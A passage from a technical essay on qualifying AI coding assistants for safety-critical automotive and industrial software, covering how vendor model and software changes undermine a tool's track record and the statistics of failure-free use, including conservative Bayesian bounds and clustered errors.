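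Even so, the proven-in-use rules are a good model for anyone compiling a tool's record. A vendor's statement that millions of developers use its assistant has the same weakness as a block of untraceable licences.

### How little a team may write

In practice, an argument from use can be very short. In EL-Sayed's slides, the row "Tools: increased confidence from use" consists of the entry about the "highly regarded" compiler. The row for the translator, where the standard expects the same kind of justification, contains only "As above".

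This entry does not give enough information to check any of the conditions in ISO 26262. It does not identify the compiler version or its settings, and the "many projects" it mentions might have used another processor. It also does not state the amount of use or list known faults. IEC 61508 does not impose the same conditions, but it does call for use in similar environments and applications, and the entry describes neither.

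One sample entry cannot show how common such arguments are, but official guidance does encourage them. The 61508 Association's guide says "fit for purpose" means that the team has used an industry-recognised set of tools suited to the target, and it advises choosing a well-known and respected manufacturer. It does not ask for an assessment of how the tool could fail until further down.

Reputation has some value as evidence. If thousands of companies compile with the same version, some will probably notice a gross fault, and a reputable supplier will publish it. The compiled program also goes through tests that would reveal many compiler errors. An equally good reputation is much weaker evidence for an AI coding assistant, because its users ask for different things and have no common language definition by which to recognise a wrong answer.

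### An AI coding assistant against the conditions

Companies commonly subscribe to an assistant that runs on the vendor's latest model, and their engineers use it in their editors for whatever they are working on. A company with this arrangement might then want to qualify the assistant under ISO 26262 for writing controller code.

| Condition | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Same purpose and comparable use cases | Needs a narrowed use |
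| Comparable environment and constraints | Needs a narrowed use |
| Sufficient data | Can meet it, if the team counts relevant outputs |
| Unchanged specification | Needs a narrowed use and requirements written by the team |
| Systematic recording of malfunctions | Fails as commonly deployed, but the team can correct this |
| Valid only for the considered version | Fails as commonly deployed |

"Writing code" is too broad a purpose for any record to support, since success with web pages is poor evidence about brake software. The company could choose a narrower purpose, such as "writing C functions of up to 50 lines that check and convert one sensor value, from a requirement in the project's template". This would make past uses comparable with future ones, and it would still cover the brake function from the earlier sections and hundreds of other functions in a car.

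The environment includes the instructions given to the model, the files it can read and the tools it can operate. An assistant that only suggests text in an editor can make different errors from an agent that can change any file in the project. The company must therefore keep these permissions constant and exclude any results obtained under different ones.

A large record of use seems easy to collect, but it may contain few relevant cases. An assistant can write more functions in a few months than a team would have generated from models in years, and a program can log each one automatically. Whether the relevant cases suffice depends on how rare a dangerous error has to be.

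The specification causes more trouble. A vendor's documentation describes the assistant's features and settings but not which code is correct for a given request. Claiming that such a specification never changes would satisfy the wording of the condition but defeat its purpose. DO-330's tool operational requirements offer a better solution. They describe what the user needs from the tool and, as Pothon points out, do not have to cover its other functions. For the sensor functions, the company could require the assistant to change only the named file and the code to treat every value outside the stated range as a sensor fault. It can keep these requirements unchanged even though nobody can specify the whole assistant.

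They also determine what counts as a malfunction. Today, an engineer who notices a missing range check will usually add it by hand or ask the assistant to try again, and neither fix gets recorded in an error list. The company would have to log each correction with its cause, including corrections made weeks later after a failed test, and the list would still omit errors that nobody notices.

The one-version restriction is the hardest condition to meet with a subscription service, because the vendor decides when the model changes. The company can meet it only if it can keep the model and its settings fixed for as long as the project relies on the record.

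A hypothetical example shows how much the evidence can shrink. Suppose the engineers have accepted 40,000 pieces of code from the assistant in two years. Of these, 6,000 were C code for controllers, and 900 of those were functions that check and convert a sensor value. The current model, with the current instructions and permissions, wrote 250 of the 900. The company started logging corrections late, so it has error records for only 100 of the 250. It can therefore base its argument on only 0.25 percent of the accepted pieces.

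The other 39,900 results are still somewhat informative. An assistant that often left out range checks in earlier projects would deserve suspicion in this one. But to use the old successes as positive evidence, the company would have to show that errors are about as frequent in the other kinds of code and with the other models. IEC 61508 allows more use of such evidence than ISO 26262 does, as long as validation makes up for the difference.

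Even a complete record of use would do less to qualify a tool for work on the brake function than for work on functions with lower ratings. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 lists this method as recommended but not highly recommended, and the assessor would expect validation as well. For a sensor function rated ASIL A or B, the same record would count as a highly recommended method, so a company that wants to try this route with an AI assistant should start there.

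## Whether an AI tool stays the same tool

An operational track record supports relying on a tool only if the record is for the same tool the project now uses. A compiler's version number and settings identify it almost completely, so ISO 26262 can tie the argument from past use to a single version. An AI coding tool usually combines a model on a vendor's servers with several pieces of software around it, and different people can change each of these at different times.

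### What fixes the tool's behaviour

The tool configuration is everything that determines an AI tool's behaviour. The table lists its parts for an assistant that writes the range check in the brake software, with an invented example of what a change in each part could do.

| Part | What it is | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced, which determine how probable each next word is | A new model limits a reading of 130 to 100 instead of treating it as a sensor fault |
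| System instructions | Standing text that the vendor or the company adds to every request | An instruction to be brief leads to shorter code without the check |
| Agent software | The program that runs the model's actions and manages the conversation | The program deletes the message in which the engineer gave the limits |
| Connected tools | Compilers, test programs and searches that the model can start | A test program stops reporting a failed test |
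| Retrieved context | Project files that the software finds and adds to the request | The search returns an outdated requirement with a different range |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the software picks words, and how long the model reasons | With less reasoning, the model overlooks the broken-sensor case |
| Serving hardware and software | The machines and programs that compute the answer | A faulty server occasionally picks a wrong symbol |

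A model name identifies only the weights, and the model behind a product name can change. GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced that this model had replaced GPT-4.1 in the business versions of the coding assistant Copilot. Copilot uses the base model when a company has enabled no other, and GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* says that GitHub switches on a new base model automatically within 60 days of choosing it. A company that had logged its code only as "written with Copilot" could not later separate the two models' results. Similarly, OpenAI's *Codex Models* explained in May 2026 that users of the coding agent Codex who name no model get the one OpenAI currently recommends, and that users could not change the default for tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud.

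The retrieved context changes whenever an engineer edits a project file, but a team can keep the search method constant and log which files it returns for each request.

### Changes behind a constant model name

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

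The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a track record from one platform would not have described the tool on another. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so 20 functions from one affected session are not 20 independent trials.

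The second fault made some servers produce very improbable output, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. A compiler rejects most syntax errors, so this fault was probably the least dangerous of the three for programmers.

The third fault came from a compiler. To correct a rounding problem, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each word and removed an older workaround that seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been masking an error in the compiler that prepares the model for Google's chips. Without it, a step that should find the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A compiler error in an AI tool can therefore affect a car's brake software even if the project's own compiler is sound.

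Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer with fewer tests would probably not have detected it either.

In spring 2026, Claude Code's quality problems came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, none of which affected customers who accessed the models directly. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. An error it introduced on 26 March and corrected on 10 April kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From 16 to 20 April, a new system instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words.

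The changes overlapped. Within 47 days, under one model name, an engineer who used Opus 4.6 with default settings got medium effort, then medium effort with the deletion error, then high effort with the error, then six days without any of these problems, and then high effort with the word limits.

A change that looks harmless can still make a tool worse. Anthropic's word limits applied to the model's remarks to the user, and several weeks of internal testing had revealed no decline. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits for both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public one, so their daily work did not test the version customers had.

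Customers can look for such changes in their own logs. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. A change in working style does not necessarily mean a higher error rate, but it would give a team good reason to stop adding new results to an old record until it has checked.

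### Random variation, changed tools and changed tasks

An AI tool can also give different answers to the same request even when nobody has changed anything, partly because the software draws each word at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable word, so the same request should always get the same answer.

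Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in 2025 that an AI model can give different answers to the same request. According to *The Unseen Variable*, an article about this work, the company sent one request 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

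The variation comes from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the machine adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. When two words are almost equally probable, such a tiny difference can decide between them, and all later words build on that choice. Willison quotes the company's conclusion that nearly all such services give varying answers mainly because server load, and with it batch size, varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of graphics processors matter too, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

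Random variation between requests does not invalidate a track record, because statistics can handle it well. If a fixed tool leaves out the range check in 1% of requests, nobody can predict which requests will fail, but each 1,000 requests will produce about ten omissions.

Changing a tool may change its error rate. After a change of model, the assistant might omit the check in 0.1% of requests or in 5%, and the team cannot tell which from the old results. The old record therefore does not apply to the changed tool unless the team has separate evidence that links the two.

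The tool may also stay the same while the work changes. A tool's operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions it is used in, including how often each occurs. Suppose an assistant makes dangerous errors in 0.2% of functions that read one sensor and in 4% of functions that compare two. If 90% of the functions read one sensor, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%. In a project with equal shares, the rate is 2.1%. The change weakens the record, but a team that has logged errors by type of task can still use it to recalculate the rate for the new mix. However, with the original mix, a record of 1,000 functions would provide only 100 cases and about four errors for estimating the two-sensor rate.

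Random variation and a changed tool can be hard to tell apart in use. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation. Fixing the temperature at zero would remove some of the random variation, but customers cannot always do so. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings that its programming interface (API) no longer accepts from the version dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions already reject any value other than the default for Opus 4.7 and later models.

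### How long a version stays available

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* appeared on 23 April 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* later reported that OpenAI would remove the model from Codex on 14 October, 174 days after the announcement, for everyone who signs in through a ChatGPT plan. OpenAI directed these users to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Customers who pay for API access can keep using GPT-5.5 for now.

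GPT-5.4 left Codex in the same way on 31 August. OpenAI (2026) told customers to update workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks beforehand, and a team can easily overlook one of these. Vaughan (2026) writes in *GPT-5.4 Retires from Codex on 31 August* that a session still set to the old model either fails or falls back to another model. Failure would be safer for the track record, since a fallback lets the work continue and may go unnoticed.

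Access through the API ends as well. GPT-5.2-Codex became generally available in Copilot on 14 January 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set its API shutdown for 23 July, about six months later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly one year after the date in the model's identifier. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them again at some point, but projects cannot rely on this.

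GitHub (2026) gives companies more time for security and safety reviews by guaranteeing "long-term support" models for 12 months from their launch. The first is GPT-5.3-Codex, which will stay in the business versions of Copilot until 4 February 2027. A company that waited for GitHub to enable the model automatically in May would have less than nine months left. On GitHub's help page, the year runs from 18 March, when GitHub chose the model, which would add six weeks, but a careful team will plan for the earlier date. Subscribers to Codex have already lost the same model, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum.

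Retiring a model does not affect the functions it has already written, and its record still supports them. But the project can no longer use the model for new functions or corrections, which a car may need for many years after its software is finished.

### What it costs to keep a tool fixed

The simplest remedy is pinning, which means specifying an exact version of the model and the agent software and refusing automatic updates. The team should also keep its own instructions under version control and log the full configuration with every result. However, customers cannot pin a vendor's servers, and pinning also preserves faults. A team that had frozen Claude Code in early April 2026 would have kept the error that deleted the model's reasoning. Pinning only the model would not have kept out the harmful word limits, which Anthropic wrote to prepare for Opus 4.7 but which also reached users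 of Opus 4.6.

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can keep the same weights and serving software for as long as the hardware works. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making answers repeatable causes an average slowdown of 34.35% in LMSYS's serving software, compared with 61.5% in the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. The LMSYS software can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the random seed. Repeatability would help meet DO-330's requirement that a tool be deterministic, although a repeatable tool can repeat the same error. The company must maintain the servers itself and give up models that vendors offer only as a service.

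When the tool has to change, a team can rerun a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. The suite has to be large to detect a small decline reliably. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of tasks and a change raises this to 5%. With 100 tasks and an alarm at five failures, the team would get a false alarm about 5% of the time and miss the real decline about 44% of the time. With 600 tasks and an alarm at 19 failures, it would miss the decline less than 2% of the time. The team should also run the suite at regular intervals, because the tool may change without the team knowing.

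Change-impact analysis reduces this work for ordinary tools. Engineers identify which functions a change could affect and repeat only the tests for those functions. If a code generator's supplier has altered only the module for lookup tables, the test results for other functions may still be valid. This can work for an AI tool when the change is confined to a connected tool, such as a new version of a test program. But new model weights can affect every answer, and the case of the word limits suggests that even one added sentence requires rerunning the whole suite.

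### Whether a better successor inherits the record

Vendors usually present a new model as better than the old one. If the old model has a good record on sensor functions and the new one makes fewer mistakes overall, it seems pedantic to restart the track record from zero. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the code change behind the deletion error, only Opus 4.7 found the error, which gives this view some support.

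That is a single error, however, and a tool's average error rate can fall while its dangerous errors become more common. Suppose the old model made 20 errors in 1,000 functions, of which 19 were type errors that the compiler rejected and one was a missing range check. The new model makes eight errors, but five of them are missing range checks. Its error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.8%, yet it is five times as likely to make the error that matters for the brakes. Something similar happened when Anthropic rewrote its word selection and fixing one fault exposed a worse one.

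New models may also follow instructions differently. One user in the forum thread about the retired Codex models felt that those models had followed specifications exactly, whereas the newer general models added things and took shortcuts. No measurements support this impression, but a track record earned with a more literal model would not contain errors caused by unrequested additions.

A team can give partial credit for a tool's track record from before a change, as IEC 61508 permits when validation makes up the difference. For example, it might count 400 well-documented functions from the old model as 100, but that fraction is hard to justify. A move to new servers with the same weights and instructions probably justifies a higher fraction than a new model does, but a general claim of progress is not enough to determine the fraction.

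The old requests are often more useful than the old score. If the team has saved all 400 with their context, it can send them to the successor and run the same tests on the new code, checking most carefully the requests that once produced an error. This gives direct evidence about the new tool within days. It does not replace the whole record, because some of the old errors may have appeared only weeks later, when the code ran with the rest of the controller. For a fair comparison, the team should run both models on the same requests several times before the old one is retired. Anthropic's minimum notice may leave 60 days to do this.

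## How much successful use is enough

A team that has kept its tool configuration fixed and found no errors can calculate how low an error rate its record supports. Safety engineers have long used this short calculation for software that runs in a product. For AI tools, the harder part is deciding what to count and whether the calculation is valid.

### The formula for use without failures

Suppose a program's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). A program that fails on average once per million hours therefore has a 37% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, so a million failure-free hours are weak evidence that a program's failure rate is below one per million hours.

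For confidence C, the clean record must be so long that a program with failure rate λ would have had only a 1 − C chance of producing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The required number of failure-free hours is about 3.0 divided by the target failure rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by that rate for 99%. To support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a team therefore needs about 3 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%.

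These figures agree with Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which gives guidance on judging existing software by its operating experience. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* works through the annex's values for SIL 2, which allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The annex requires 30 million hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%, which are the formula's results for 10⁻⁷, the strict end of that range. EL-Sayed's 3 million hours for SIL 1 are also based on the strict end of the SIL's range. ISO 26262's clause on proven-in-use components requires only 70% confidence, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ under that clause takes 12 million hours.

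*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples but calls the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from assessors that many developers simply put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. IEC has revised Annex D for the third edition, with new explanations and examples.

### What counts as a failure

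Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a safety function can fail even when there is no danger. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a temperature spike in a reactor and the relief valve does not open. The reactor was never too hot, but the valve's failure to open still counts against the reliability of the safety function.

The same principle applies to a coding tool. A hazardous escaped error can be defined as one that the tool introduces in an accepted change, that passes every later check, and that would make a safety function violate its requirements in a situation the product has to handle. The missing range check in the brake software counts from the day of release, even if no pedal sensor has broken yet.

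This error rate depends on both the tool and the later checks. If a project's tests catch nine out of ten dangerous errors, dropping those tests makes the rate ten times as high, even though the tool hasn't changed.

Each accepted change is one trial, and a change with two hazardous errors is one failed trial. The team should define a change in advance so that it can't improve its figures by splitting large changes into small ones. If each change has error probability p, the chance of n clean changes is (1 − p)^n. For small p, the number of clean changes needed for confidence C is almost exactly −ln(1 − C)/p, the same formula with changes in place of hours.

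### A company with 600 changes a month

A company that accepts 600 AI-written changes a month for its controllers might want to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains a hazardous escaped error. At 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 error-free changes (3.0/10⁻⁴), which would take 50 months. Even at the 70% confidence that ISO 26262 accepts for components, it would need about 12,000 changes, which would take 20 months.

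Few models stay available that long. If the company can use one version for six months, roughly the time Codex subscribers will have had GPT-5.5, it collects 3,600 changes. If none of them contains an error, they support a bound of 3.0/3,600, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

A controller built from 600 such changes has about a 6% chance of containing at least one hazardous error if the error rate is 10⁻⁴ per change, and almost a 40% chance if the rate is 8 × 10⁻⁴. The true rate may be much lower than 8 × 10⁻⁴, but six months of clean use cannot show that at 95% confidence.

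After one observed error, the company needs a longer record to meet the original target. If a record would contain m errors on average, the probability of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.74. The company therefore needs about 47,000 changes (79 months) rather than 30,000. With two errors, it needs about 63,000. Analog Devices gives the general version of this calculation, which uses the chi-squared distribution.

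*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a rule from 1997 for what to do after correcting the cause of a failure, which is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the correction changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count from zero, which a team may be tempted to do. Users of an AI tool have particular reason to follow the rule because they cannot repair the model, and a new instruction meant to prevent the error may cause others.

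### The conditions behind the numbers

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure. Future work must also have the same mix of inputs as past work. The team must also have noticed every failure, which is a large assumption for a coding tool.

Ladkin and Littlewood show how easily an impressive record can fail to meet these conditions. In their example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. But an operating system keeps information in memory, so what it does in one hour depends on earlier hours. The smallest plausible trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including the order and timing of all its inputs. Hardly any such run will occur twice, so the client cannot show that future runs will resemble past ones.

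They also explain why a *similar* mix of inputs is not enough. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite a perfect history. Similarly, an AI coding tool might consistently mishandle one unfamiliar kind of sensor.

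Ladkin and Littlewood also require a program to be deterministic and effectively stateless, meaning that earlier inputs don't affect its current output. An AI coding tool usually meets neither requirement. Random variation alone has little effect on the arithmetic. State is a more serious problem because a coding agent works with earlier messages in the session and with files it may have changed itself, so one misunderstanding can affect many later changes.

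### The limits described in 1993

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much dependability anyone can demonstrate for complex software. One of its examples is the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the formula, a single copy of the software would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate this. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

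Correcting faults as they appear improves reliability less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Between those two points, the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. Testing finds the faults that often cause failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

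Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in the same year. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers for the conclusion that statistical evaluation alone rarely gives enough confidence in safety-related software.

Later writers often took the 1993 argument to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set any such limit. The lowest probability a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment detects wrong results.

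AI tools fit this later account well. A company could send 30,000 tasks to a model within days instead of waiting 50 months. But the tasks would have to match the company's real operational profile, and someone would have to check 30,000 pieces of code reliably enough to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

### Combining the record with earlier beliefs

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% in the formula means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being better than the bound.

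Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI assistants make hazardous errors at a rate just above 10⁻⁴ per change, and the other 100 never make any. After 30,000 changes each, all 100 perfect assistants will have clean records, and so will about 45 of the 900, by luck. So 31% of the 145 assistants with clean records are worse than the bound, rather than 5%.

To calculate the probability that a particular tool is good enough, an assessor needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible error rates before the record began. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates that make the observed record likely. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every range of possible rates, and no assessor has evidence for that much detail.

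Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the few prior beliefs the assessor can defend. It then takes whichever prior compatible with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion. This worst-case prior shows what the evidence has not ruled out. Salako and Muhammad emphasise that it does not describe what the assessor believes.

This caution increases the amount of failure-free use required. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by assuming that all failure probabilities are equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only part of that assumption, namely how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges meet.

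### A worked example of the worst case

Suppose validation and other evidence have made an assessor 90% confident, before the record begins, that the assistant's rate of hazardous escaped errors is at most 10⁻⁴ per change. The assessor has no view on how the 90% is distributed below that rate, or the remaining 10% above it. The company then records 3,600 error-free changes, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is below 10⁻³. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a theorem from earlier work that can be used to calculate this.

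The least favourable prior makes the clean record as unlikely as possible for a good tool and as likely as possible for a bad one. It therefore puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴, the highest rate the assessor's belief allows. At that rate, the chance of 3,600 clean changes is (1 − 10⁻⁴)^3600, or 0.698. The other 10% goes to 10⁻³, the lowest rate at which the claim is false, where the chance of a clean record is (1 − 10⁻³)^3600, or 0.027. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in a rate below 10⁻³:

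(0.9 × 0.698) / (0.9 × 0.698 + 0.1 × 0.027) = 0.996

Six months of clean use have raised the worst-case confidence from 90% to about 99.6%.

For the stricter claim of 10⁻⁴, however, the clean record leaves the worst-case confidence at 90%. The remaining 10% of the probability could lie just above 10⁻⁴, where a clean record is practically as likely as at 10⁻⁴ itself. Both terms then contain the same factor of 0.698, which cancels out and leaves 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. Because the two rates can be almost equal, the factors also cancel for longer records, and the worst-case confidence stays at 90% after 30,000 changes or even 3 million.

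| Claim about the error rate | Before use | After 3,600 clean changes | After 30,000 clean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 92.8% | 99.5% |
| Below 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
| Below 10⁻³ | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Successful use can give an assessor confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ only if the assessor already has some confidence in a lower rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident in 10⁻⁵ reaches 92.6% confidence in 10⁻⁴ after 3,600 clean changes and 99.3% after 30,000. That initial confidence needs separate evidence, because drawing it from the same record would count the same successes twice.

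A single error can defeat the argument, because it reduces the worst-case confidence in an error rate below 10⁻³ to zero, however many clean changes follow. The assessor's belief also allows the 90% probability to lie at a rate of exactly zero, and the least favourable prior now puts it there. A tool with that rate could never have produced the error, so Bayes' theorem eliminates the 90% and leaves only the 10% assigned to high rates.

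Salako and Muhammad find the same effect in their own calculations. Although it seems extremely harsh, they defend it as a sign that the assessor started with too little evidence. The assessor can avoid it by also justifying a belief that the tool is good but not perfect, which is easy to accept for a language model. With such a belief, one failure raises the requirement in their 46-demand example to between 52,000 and 63,000 demands. The corresponding figure is about 9,200 if all failure probabilities are assumed to be equally likely.

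### When errors come in groups

These calculations all treat each change as an independent trial, but software failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao list several reasons. Inputs that trigger the same fault may be similar and arrive one after another. A first failure can also leave the program in a corrupted state that causes more failures, or the conditions of use can become steadily harder.

Errors from AI coding tools are likely to cluster at least by task type, prompt and codebase. A model that compares two sensors incorrectly in one function will probably do so in every function of that kind. If a shared prompt template wrongly gives the pedal range as 0 to 1,000, every function written from it may contain that limit. An assistant also uses existing files as examples, so once a project contains a function without a range check, the assistant may copy its structure into the next ten.

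Suppose the 3,600 changes came from 60 prompt templates, 60 from each, and each template always produces either good code or a hazardous error. The company then has only 60 independent trials. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of templates that produce hazardous errors is about 5%, nearly 60 times the earlier bound of 8 × 10⁻⁴. Real changes will rarely be so closely linked, but a team that hasn't logged the task type, prompt and codebase of each change cannot tell how close its changes are to this extreme.

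Salako and Zhao account for such doubts with a model that has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster. At the extreme, all the tests succeed or fail together, so software that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, no matter how many there are.

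Even a small doubt of this kind can change the result. The assessor in the worked example was 90% confident in a rate of at most 10⁻⁴. Suppose 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points cover the possibility that errors cluster. In the worst case, all 5 points go to a tool with a rate of 10⁻³ whose changes all succeed or fail together, which gives it a 99.9% chance of a clean record of any length. The worst-case confidence in a rate below 10⁻³ then peaks at about 93% after some 2,200 clean changes, and falls to 92.4% after 3,600 and 47% after 30,000.

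More success can eventually lower confidence in a tool. A tool with an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per change and independent errors has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 changes without one, so a record that clean begins to look suspicious because the tasks may all have been easy or the checks may have missed errors. Salako and Zhao find that confidence in protection software also rises and then falls as successes accumulate, with a 5% probability of clustered outcomes eventually driving worst-case confidence towards zero. In another of their examples, 100,000 tests without failure support an upper bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure, at 99% confidence, if the tests are certainly independent. Doubts about independence can weaken that bound to 0.1.

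The decline does not occur if the software might be free of faults, as a very simple protection system might be. Salako and Zhao do not expect automated driving software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reason applies to AI coding tools.

A few isolated errors can help, because they show that the changes do not all succeed or fail together. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, but the errors greatly increase the number of clean changes the team needs. More practically, the team can reduce the doubt directly by spreading its record over many task types, prompts and codebases. It can then calculate a second, pessimistic bound that counts each group as one trial.

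### Which integrity levels a record can reach

An error rate per change can be converted to a SIL only roughly. Suppose a safety function that acts on demand consists of 20 AI-written changes, any hazardous error in them disables it, and tool errors may account for a tenth of the failure probability that the SIL allows, with the rest left for hardware and other causes. Analog Devices mentions a similar 10% share for a single component as one possible reason why Annex D uses the strict end of each band. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 per demand, so the rate of hazardous errors per change can be at most 0.1 × 0.1/20, or 5 × 10⁻⁴.

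| Level | Highest error rate per change | Error-free changes at 95% confidence | Time at 600 changes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 | 10 months |
| SIL 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | about 8 years |
| SIL 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 | about 83 years |
| SIL 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million | about 830 years |

A record can therefore support a SIL 1 claim by itself if the company can keep one tool configuration for ten months, the changes are close to independent and the checks reveal the errors. A much larger company might collect enough changes for SIL 2 in the same time, but it would have to show that its teams use the same configuration for comparable work. No ordinary company could collect enough changes to support a SIL 3 or SIL 4 claim through use alone. The ratings in ISO 26262 follow a similar pattern, since the standard highly recommends a record of use for a TCL3 tool only up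 to ASIL B.

The assumption that every error disables the function is deliberately severe. The real risk may be far lower because, for example, a missing range check matters only when the sensor breaks. But a team that wants to claim this lower risk needs evidence of how often the triggering conditions occur, and the record of the tool's use does not provide it.

At the higher levels, a record can still strengthen a case that rests mainly on other evidence, as when it raised the assessor's confidence that the rate was below 10⁻³ from 90% to 99.6%. It can also expose a bad tool quickly, provided that somebody recognises the errors. If one change in 100 contains a hazardous error, the company has a 95% chance of encountering at least one within 300 changes, or about two weeks.

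## Whether the record counts the errors that matter

The bounds in the previous section assume that the team notices every hazardous error. But an error list can be empty either because the tool made no errors or because nobody found them, so the team also has to measure how well it finds errors.

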